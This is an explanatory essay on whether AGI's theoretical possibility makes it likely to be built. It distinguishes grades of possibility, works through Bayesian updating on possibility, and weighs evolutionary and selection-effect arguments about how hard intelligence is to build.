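# Whether the theoretical possibility of artificial general intelligence makes it likely to be built

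## What does it mean to say that a technology is possible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. This working definition is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review whose contributors include nominees of 30 countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several rival definitions. Some compare the machine with a typical worker, and others with the best professionals.

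Many people expect AGI because human brains exist, obey the laws of physics, and already do what AGI would do. They conclude that AGI is possible, and so it will come. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of this argument in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he asked why a digital one could not do the same things. He called this the "one sentence summary" of why AI will match human abilities. He predicted that AI will do everything people can do, in three, five or maybe ten years.

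In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer with the right program can emulate any physical object as finely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Deutsch rightly saw no conflict between these statements, since a technology can be possible before anyone knows how to build it. He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, but that it would have to be among the best ideas ever.

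Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept the premise too. They are strict materialists, but they hold that nobody will ever build AGI because nobody can obtain the equations and measurements needed to model a system as complex as a human being. They call this impossibility, but their claim is about what people can find out, and it is consistent with Deutsch's view that the brain is physical. People who agree that intelligence involves nothing non-physical can evidently hold very different views about whether AGI can be built.

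The brain is an existence proof, an actual instance showing that something can exist. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. The term comes from mathematics, where someone can prove that a solution exists without knowing how to find it. Landgrebe and Smith give an example from neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Mathematicians have proved that a simple network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as anyone likes, so suitable settings for the network exist. That doesn't mean training on a finite amount of data will ever find them. A bird is more helpful than a theorem alone, because people can catch it and study how it works, but it is still an instance of a flying animal, not of an aeroplane. Likewise, the brain is an instance of general intelligence that no engineer made.

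### From possible to achieved

The word "possible" covers claims of very different strength. People making the everyday argument treat the eight claims below as one. Each of the first seven is followed by a case outside AI in which that claim holds and the next one fails. Some of the cases come from two papers on what "feasible" means in politics and ethics, *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) and *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012).

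1. *Logically possible.* The description contains no contradiction. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass fails even here. Levitating to the moon passes, but the laws of nature forbid it.

2. *Physically possible.* The laws of nature do not rule the thing out, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to do it. Engineers build devices that draw random numbers from radioactive decay. If quantum theory is right that the decay is truly random, no ordinary program can do the same job, because a program that starts twice from the same input gives the same output twice.

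3. *Computable.* At least one algorithm would do the task, given unlimited time and memory. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs. But each extra disc doubles the number of moves, and 64 discs at one move a second would take about 585 billion years.

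4. *Tractable.* A computer can do the task with resources that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Polynomials can still be enormous. A procedure that needs the tenth power of the problem's size counts as tractable, and on a problem of size 1,000 it takes 10^30 steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need some 30,000 years.

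5. *Feasible.* People with realistic resources would be reasonably likely to succeed if they made a serious attempt. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard with ripe grapes and no pickers nearby. A team several countries away could fly in and save the crop, so the harvest is feasible, but the cost may make it a bad idea.

6. *Worth building.* The benefits justify the cost to somebody who could pay it. Brennan and Southwood describe a father who could easily go to his daughter's hockey game on Saturday morning. Suppose that the game is well worth the trip. He is lazy, and he stays in bed with the newspaper.

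7. *Achieved.* Somebody does it at some time. The builders of the Sydney Opera House meant to finish in 1963, and it opened in 1973.

8. *Achieved by a given date.* This is what a forecaster asserts who says "within ten years".

The order is only rough. Computability and tractability matter for tasks that a program performs, but not for building a bridge. People also build many things that aren't worth building. And intractability describes how fast the work grows with the size of a problem, so small cases can still be manageable, as when a child finishes the Tower of Hanoi with five discs.

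Still, the list helps show how far the everyday argument gets. The existence of brains establishes that general intelligence is logically and physically possible. If Deutsch is right about computers, it is also computable. But his proviso, "enough time and memory", raises the question of tractability, and brains and physics are not enough to establish that or anything later on the list. Sutskever's prediction is at the far end, so supporting it also requires evidence about algorithms, costs, motives and speed.

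### Feasibility as success given an attempt

Of the eight claims, feasibility is the hardest to define. Political philosophers have worked on it because people often dismiss a reform as infeasible without explaining what they mean. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith begin with a rough definition, in which feasible outcomes are those that people "could actually bring about". This definition is hard to apply because the meaning of "could" is unclear.

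Brennan and Southwood call an action feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success *conditional upon trying*. They reject two simpler definitions. The first is logical possibility, which is too broad because a person with no medical training could perform a successful brain operation without contradiction or any breach of physical law, yet the operation is infeasible. The second is sufficient likelihood, which correctly rules out the operation but wrongly rules out a lazy father going to a game. Nothing prevents him from going and it would not be hard, but he will almost certainly miss it because he is unlikely to try.

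This differs from the probability that the thing happens. If we ignore lucky accidents, in which something comes about although nobody attempted it, the two are related by

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Some invented numbers show why the chance of trying should be kept separate from the chance of succeeding. Suppose the father has a 2% chance of trying to get to the game and a 95% chance of arriving if he tries, so his overall chance is 1.9%. Now suppose a woman with no medical training has a friend who will die without brain surgery. She has a 95% chance of attempting the operation and a 2% chance of succeeding if she does, so her overall chance is also 1.9%. A bribe would greatly improve the father's chance but barely change hers, because she is already very likely to try.

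AGI looks much more like the operation than the hockey game, because people are trying to build it. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had neither a product nor revenue when The Decoder reported that it was worth more than $30 billion. Since the chance of an attempt is already close to one, most of the disagreement about whether AGI will come has to be about the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. The fact that AGI is possible gives the least guidance about that chance. It rules out the reason that levitation has no chance of success, but not much else.

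Lawford-Smith argues that we cannot settle whether something is infeasible until we specify who would do it, and when and where the result is due. She cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class, so she has the ability to speak it later. Similarly, the claim "AGI is feasible" is incomplete until it specifies who would build it, where, and by when. One might reasonably accept the claim for the world's richest companies over a century but reject it for the same companies over five years.

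Lawford-Smith's other refinement is to treat feasibility as a matter of degree. On a yes-or-no account, an outcome is feasible if some agent has an available action with *any* chance above zero of bringing it about. Clearing a whole vineyard before the grapes rot might then be feasible for a lone picker as well as for a full team, if we are too cautious to put her chances at exactly zero. The yes-or-no account is close to useless for AGI, because nearly everyone except outright deniers such as Landgrebe and Smith would grant a chance above zero, and their disagreements would remain.

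*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* argues that the conditional account misses a large class of ordinary judgments about feasibility, because it starts by supposing that people try and so leaves out whatever stops them from trying. In technology, such obstacles might be a legal ban or a lack of funding. This seems right as an objection to a definition of "feasible". It matters less for a forecast, since these obstacles can lower the first factor in the formula without changing the second. But the objection does show that starting an attempt has to be distinguished from sustaining it. A serious attempt at AGI might take decades, and investors who pay for its first years may not pay for the rest. People have almost certainly started, but it is less certain that they will continue for as long as it takes.

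### From possible to inevitable

Critics have long complained that AI researchers skip these distinctions. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is a recent and forceful example. Cognitive scientists have long worked with the idea that human thinking is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. The paper accepts that idea as a tool for explaining the mind. But it argues that the AI field took the theoretical possibility that computation could explain cognition to imply that engineers can build such cognition in practice, and then presented the result as inevitable in the short term.

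The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." The line comes from his 2005 reply to *So How Does the Mind Work?*, in which the psychologist Steven Pinker defended the view that the mind is a system of computing organs shaped by natural selection.

The early history of AI gives the complaint some support. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by the year 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without anyone contradicting them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, went further in 1957, announcing that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A few years later the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described the field's working hypothesis that human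 thinking is information processing, that science can explain it completely, and that programmers can make digital computers carry out whatever processes science explains. Van Rooij and colleagues single out the last step as the point where a thesis about explaining thinking became a promise about engineering it.

Deutsch counted Turing's prediction as a failure, but a missed date refutes only the claim about the date. It is some evidence that the problem was harder than Turing thought, and it leaves open whether anyone will solve it. Simon gave no year, only the "visible future", so nobody could ever show that his prediction had failed.

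Van Rooij and colleagues also have an argument against inevitability that does not rest on history. They treat building AGI as a search through a vast space of possible programs for one that works. Anyone who says the search is *bound* to succeed in practice must have a procedure that will find such a program, if one exists, in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has produced one, and van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem, that no such procedure can exist for learning human-like behaviour from data.

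Even without the theorem, this seems a good reply to anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but it is a weaker reply to someone who thinks AGI is merely likely. Engineers regularly succeed without a guarantee in advance, and a forecaster who puts the chance at 70% doesn't claim to have one. That forecaster still needs some evidence beyond the existence of brains, and most would now point to what AI systems can already do.

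As of late 2026, AI systems can already do a good deal. Even Landgrebe and Smith, writing in October, called language models "very effective and efficient" at software engineering when people review the output carefully. People disagree about how far high test scores reflect general ability, and there is not yet general agreement that any system is AGI.

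## How much should learning that something is possible raise its probability?

A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI at 70% has usually taken into account that AGI is possible. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much that fact can raise the estimate. The figures in the worked examples are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, except for the few that come from named forecasters.

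Let $A$ stand for "somebody achieves AGI by a certain date" and $M$ for "AGI is physically possible". The probabilities here are degrees of belief. The laws of nature either allow AGI or they don't, so $P(M)$ measures how confident someone is that they do. By definition, the probability of $A$ given $M$ is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of $M$:

$$P(A \mid M) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } M)}{P(M)}.$$

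Whatever people achieve must have been possible. So "$A$ and $M$" is true exactly when $A$ is true, and the top of the fraction is simply $P(A)$:

$$P(A \mid M) = \frac{P(A)}{P(M)}.$$

Learning that AGI is possible multiplies the forecast by exactly $1/P(M)$, where $P(M)$ is the prior probability that AGI is possible. Since $P(M)$ is never more than one, this never lowers the forecast.

The same reasoning applies whenever a hypothesis entails a piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) adds that when a hypothesis entails two pieces of evidence, the less expected one supports it more. If every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, the chest pain would be stronger evidence of one because it is much rarer. Likewise, only someone who didn't expect AGI to be possible should treat its possibility as strong evidence that it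 will be built.

### Doubters and believers

Suppose two people agree that, if AGI is possible, there is a 30% chance that somebody will build it by a certain date. One is 90% sure that it is possible, so her forecast is 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. Learning that AGI is possible raises her forecast to 30%. The other is only 10% sure, so learning the same thing raises his forecast tenfold, from 3% to 30%.

| Confidence that AGI is possible | Forecast before | Forecast after | Multiplied by |
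|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29.7% | 30% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 27% | 30% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 30% | 100 |

Everyone in the table ends at 30%. A demonstration that AGI is possible can bring doubters up to the level of people who never doubted it, but it can't raise anyone above that level. If the chance of success, given that AGI is possible, were 2% instead of 30%, they would all end at 2%.

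Someone can become more confident that AGI is possible without becoming certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such partial learning, in which the new forecast is an average of the forecasts for the two cases, possible and impossible, weighted by the new degrees of belief in each. AGI has no chance of being built if it is impossible, so the forecast should rise in proportion to confidence that it is possible. Someone whose confidence rises from 50% to 80% should raise their forecast from 15% to 24%.

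Learning that AGI is possible makes it more likely to arrive at all, but gives no reason to think that it will arrive early if it does, because the formula multiplies the probability for every date by the same number. For example, someone who is 50% sure that AGI is possible might give it a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2100. On learning that it is possible, this person should double both figures, to 10% and 40%, so the chance for 2035 is still a quarter of the chance for 2100. The fact that AGI is possible therefore can't by itself justify Sutskever's "three, five or maybe ten years".

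### Starting from zero

The table stops at 1% because the formula would divide by zero for someone who gave the possibility of AGI zero probability. Many philosophers have held that a rational person never starts at zero, a principle they call regularity. Hájek states it in *Staying Regular?*: "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive."

In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang describes three reasons people have given for assigning every possibility a probability above zero. The first is that a probability of zero calls for incontrovertible evidence, which we rarely have. The second is that we should stay open to changing our minds, and standard updating can never raise a probability from zero. The third is that someone who gives AGI a probability of zero should be willing to stake $100 on its never arriving in return for no prize, a bet that can lose money but can't win any.

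The best-known objection involves an infinitely fine dart that is equally likely to land on any point of a board. It must land somewhere, but the probability that it lands on any particular point is zero. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) proved more generally that if there are too many mutually exclusive outcomes to fit in a numbered list, even an endless one, some of them must have probability zero. The points on a dartboard are an example. At most ten such outcomes can each have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a hundred can each have at least a hundredth, and so on, so all the outcomes with positive probability can be put in a numbered list.

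David Lewis and other defenders of regularity replied that such outcomes should get infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hájek uses a theorem by Alexander Pruss to answer that, whatever system of numbers the defenders choose, regularity will fail for a large enough set of possibilities. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* he rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. The dispute continues. In *Not staying regular?*, Thong (2025) shows that four claims about rational belief cannot all be true, although philosophers have defended three of them and the fourth is at least plausible. One of the four is that rational degrees of belief are ordinary real numbers.

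The dispute over regularity doesn't matter much for AGI. The dart hitting one exact point is an infinitely specific outcome, but "somebody builds AGI by 2100" could come true in a vast number of ways, so it is more like the dart landing somewhere in a region of unknown size. One can reject regularity as a general rule and still think that zero is a poor forecast for AGI.

Regularity requires a probability above zero but doesn't specify how far above. The statistician Dennis Lindley wanted people to leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, and suggested that one in a million would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a version of the principle that covers every logically consistent proposition, so levitating to the moon must also have a positive probability. A forecaster could give AGI one chance in a million or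 99 in a hundred without violating regularity.

### Counting possibility only once

Once someone is certain that AGI is possible, $P(M)$ is one and the multiplier is one. Hearing the argument again should change nothing.

The argument that AGI is possible comes in several forms, so it is easy to count it more than once. One form is that brains exist, another is that no known law forbids thinking machines, and a third is that a computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object. These may persuade different people, but all three support the same claim, that AGI is possible. Someone who starts out 50% sure of that claim can at most double their forecast that AGI will be built, however many such arguments they hear. If they doubled it once for each of the three, a forecast of 15% would become an impossible 120%.

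A subtler mistake is to estimate the chance of AGI from the current state of the technology and then add a few points because AGI is possible. This counts the possibility twice, because the forecaster already knew about brains and already assumed that the task was possible when estimating the chance that engineers would succeed.

Evidence that someone already has can still give them reason to change how confident they are. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This rightly made him more confident in the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his response is a problem for the standard rule of updating, under which evidence that someone is already certain of can't change their confidence in a theory. A natural reply is that Einstein learned that the theory and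 the old data were connected. Similarly, a person might know about brains for decades and only then consider what they imply about machines. That person may reasonably raise their forecast for artificial general intelligence, but only the first time they make the connection.

Most people who forecast AGI for a living took its possibility into account long ago. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, is confident that people will eventually build AGI but "highly uncertain" about when. Further proof that AGI is possible would therefore not change the group's forecasts, but new measurements do. In early 2026 it brought forward its dates for when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its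 reasons included results from newly released models and a revised estimate by two of its forecasters that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 4 months, instead of every 5.5.

Expert opinion more broadly has changed in a similar way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expert forecasts for AGI moved from around mid-century towards the near term within five years. The case that AGI is possible, based on the laws of physics and the existence of brains, did not change in that time.

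### Possible, pursued and successful

Putting possibility in front of the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds gives three factors, each of which assumes that the ones before it hold:

$$P(A) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{seriously pursued}) \times P(\text{successful by the date}).$$

Suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI is possible. They think that if it is, there is a 90% chance that people will pursue it seriously for as long as it takes, and that if people do, there is a 40% chance that they will succeed by a given date. The forecast for that date is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 34%. Becoming certain that AGI is possible would raise the forecast only to 36%. If they stayed 95% sure but raised the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the forecast would rise to 51%.

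Some forecasters, such as the researcher Tom Davidson, assign some probability to AGI being impossible. But if someone is already almost certain that AGI is possible, learning that it is should only slightly raise their probability that it will be built.

People who agree that AGI is possible can still disagree widely about how likely it is to be built by a given date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* in an essay contest whose judges gave AGI a chance of between about 10% and 45% by 2043. For the contest, AGI meant AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AGI was possible, and likely in the long run, but they estimated its chance of arriving by 2043 by multiplying ten factors. These included a 60% chance that researchers would invent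 the necessary algorithms, a 16% chance that running costs would fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and a 70% chance that wars would not derail the work. The product was 0.4%. The judges' estimates were between 25 and 110 times as high, even though both sides thought AGI was possible.

They wrote in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They also acknowledged a well-known weakness of their method, that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this error the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would clear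 the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should go up. Yudkowsky adds that forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer middling probabilities, which shrink the product with every extra stage.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this, for instance by assuming that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023. A critic in the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that an unexpectedly good result in one area can make up for a poor one in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives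 one in 32, when the right answer is one in two. He later conceded that the cost estimate allowed for very efficient algorithms, but he still could not see what some of the other factors represented.

It can still be reasonable to split up a forecast. The blogger niplav (2024) had a version of GPT-4 forecast 100 questions, both directly and by multiplying conditional factors. Niplav had expected the direct forecasts to do better, but the multiplied ones did, scoring −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect. This was one small test of a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence about human forecasters. But with only three factors, middling guesses have much less room to compound. Arithmetic also limits the effect of the first factor. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI is possible can raise their forecast by at most about a twentieth of its current value by becoming certain, whatever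 the other two factors are.

### Evidence that the task is easy

The last factor depends largely on how difficult AGI is to build. Suppose that it is certainly possible and that people will certainly pursue it. The task is equally likely to be easy, with an 80% chance of success by the date, or hard, with a 10% chance. The forecast is then

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

A proof that no law of nature forbids AGI leaves this probability at 45%. AGI is possible in both the easy case and the hard case, so the proof is not evidence for one over the other.

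Now suppose that engineers get part of the system to work, and that this partial success is four times as likely if the task is easy as if it is hard. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the task is easy rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. The forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%.

Evidence of this sort can also lower a forecast, but learning that something is possible never does. If engineers try and fail, and their failure is four times as likely when the task is hard as when it is not, the forecast drops to 24%.

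For someone who still doubts that AGI is possible, a partial success can raise the forecast that it will be built by more than a proof of possibility would. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, a 40% chance that it is easy and a 40% chance that it is hard. Their forecast starts at 36%, and a proof would raise it to 45%. A partial success that had an 80% chance of happening if AGI is easy, 20% if it is hard and 10% if it is impossible would raise the forecast from 36% to 63%. It would cut the chance that AGI is impossible to about 5%, and make the easy case much more likely than the hard one.

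A detailed design can have the same effect if engineers are more likely to come up with a convincing one when the task is easy.

The forecast depends heavily on the ratio of four, and people can disagree about that ratio after watching the same machine. One person sees an AI system write good software and thinks this would be very surprising if general intelligence were still far off. Another thinks machines could do this just as well even if general intelligence were extremely hard to build. For the second person the ratio is one, and the forecast stays at 45%. People can disagree in a similar way about the brain, which is a working example of general intelligence and so might be evidence about difficulty as well as possibility.

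## Does the human brain show that engineers can build its equal?

The brain's origin may be better evidence than its existence of how hard human-level intelligence is to build. Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning or understanding. Engineers can plan and understand, so perhaps they can do the same with less trouble. If so, even someone who has never doubted that AGI is possible should think it more likely to be built.

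### From evolution to engineering

Hans Moravec, then a roboticist at Stanford University, made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay he drafted in 1976. He held that engineering and evolution face the same limits. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine them. Because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, both have to work in stages, assembling small units into larger ones, as evolution did with amino acids, cells and organs. He concluded that designing the equal of something that has evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared the case with birds and flight, and expected engineers to match human intelligence in about as long as other technologies had taken.

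The argument that engineers can build the brain's equal because the brain exists assumes that people can design whatever can evolve. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so even if engineers face the same limits, a few thousand researchers might fail where a search on that scale succeeded. Moravec answered that human culture develops new abilities much faster than biological evolution does.

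Hans Moravec thought that AI mainly lacked computing power, because the machines of the 1970s were up to a million times too slow. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned note apparently by his adviser John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled thinking in the early 1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of that decade he thought it would take about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s he expected an affordable machine with enough power in 2020 or 2030. He used the brain as his example throughout, but his dates moved because he changed his mind about how much computing power was needed and how much people would pay for it.

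The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. As Chalmers (2010) put it in *The Singularity*:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI of at least that level before long.

Chalmers concluded that such AI will arrive before long, by which he meant within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention stops people from using their ability to build it. His second premise is that engineers can match what evolution produced. He defended it by arguing that people can use intelligence to find in a short time what evolution found without intelligence.

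A critic could reject this premise by saying that evolution needed enormous luck, so he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to limit them to intelligence that arose without such luck. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first harder to establish, because although biologists know that evolution produced human intelligence, they don't know whether it needed extraordinary luck.

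### Two versions of the argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the assumption about luck a separate premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They distinguished an argument about how difficult the problem is from an argument about running evolution again on computers.

| | From problem difficulty | From evolutionary algorithms |
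|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Evolution produced human intelligence | Evolution produced human intelligence |
| Assumption about luck | If it did, this was not hard for evolution | If it did, this was not hard for evolution |
| Step to engineering | What is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will before long be fast enough to match evolution's search |
| Conclusion | Engineers will probably build human-level AI before too long | Evolutionary programs will produce human-level AI before long |

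The argument from problem difficulty requires only that people can solve any problem that evolution can solve without great luck. It doesn't require engineers to use an evolutionary algorithm, which is a program that generates many varied candidates, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that this claim needs support from something other than evolution, such as AI researchers' record of finding new methods. Someone optimistic enough about those researchers does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect success even on problems that evolution could not solve.

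In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution as giving an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering intelligence. His examples of things people achieved more easily than evolution include supersonic flight and nuclear fission, where theory and planning helped. These are good evidence that foresight can be a large advantage. But evolution has more time and larger populations, and nobody knows in advance which advantage matters more for a given problem. The bound holds for AGI only if engineers can search for designs for intelligence at least as well as evolution did.

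### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not show this. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or it might take such luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 ever produces it. In either case, everyone who evolves to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

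This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only those whose existence depends on an event can observe it. Observers are certain to find that they evolved, whether evolving intelligence was easy or hard, so this finding should not change their opinion about the difficulty. An engineer's partial success is better evidence because it is more likely if the task is easy.

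Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have evolved on a planet without it. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%. We can't reason this way about intelligence, because observers like us would always find it on their own planet.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two leading rules lead to very different answers. The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for theories that imply more observers exist.

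Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so you should now be about 99% sure of heads. With self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this advantage, so you end up 50% sure of heads.

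In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. Under self-sampling from evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer from our own evolution how hard it was. Self-indication multiplies the odds that most planets with life produce intelligence, rather than that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, by about 10^1000, because the first theory implies that many more beings like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

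Few people would want a forecast of AGI to depend on that bet. The same rule, self-indication, implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Defenders of self-indication accept this result. Anyone who doesn't must base the case on evidence that the selection effect does not affect.

### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

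Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life are evidence of how readily intelligence evolves. Moravec collected examples of such animals. In one film, an octopus puzzles for a long time over a lobster in a corked bowl, then goes straight to the bowl and pulls out the cork.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Tool use in such distantly related animals makes it unlikely that the path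 from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals needed extraordinary luck.

The evidence leaves both the start and the end of that path uncertain. Neurons evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them, perhaps with some obscure feature that made brains easy to extend and could have arisen by luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stretch might be the hard one. But humans may have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over their habitats, in which case the lack of rivals is weak evidence that the last stretch was hard. A crow's brain may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human abilities, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be of little use for anything else.

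In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed another clue, which is that humans appeared fairly late in the period during which the Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared earlier. Carter inferred that it usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, and that we are on one of the few planets where it happened in time. He proposed that evolution had to pass through a few *hard steps*. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) describes these steps as "against the odds within the allowed time".

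The number of such steps affects when we should expect to appear. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps within a time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. So among the planets where intelligence arises at all, the share on which it has arisen by a fraction $x$ of the habitable period is

$$\frac{(x\,t_h)^n}{t_h^{\,n}} = x^n,$$

where $t_h$ is the length of the whole period. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so $x$ is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have produced intelligence by this point. With seven, the share is 0.8^7, or 21%, the figure that the economist Robin Hanson obtained. With twenty it is about 1%. There were probably not many hard steps, then, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one took place in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

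This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour, and supposes that we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that takes 100 hours on average and one that takes a million years will both have taken a fraction of an hour, because any attempt that took longer failed. A single step between apes and humans could therefore have been extremely improbable, and we could not tell from the dates.

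Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". They judge that self-indication strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while self-sampling gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". They also say that, without self-indication, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. Their conclusion concerns only how hard intelligence was to evolve and leaves open whether engineers can do what evolution did.

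### Were there any hard steps?

Biologists and Earth scientists have since reopened the question of whether hard steps exist. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable.

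Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Some of these innovations may have arisen several times in lineages that later died out. In other cases, the first species to arrive may have kept out the rest. Most algae and plants can photosynthesise because of one ancient event in which a complex cell took in a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought the first event was unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

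Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival without appealing to luck. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. We may have appeared late because the planet took that long to become suitable. They claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

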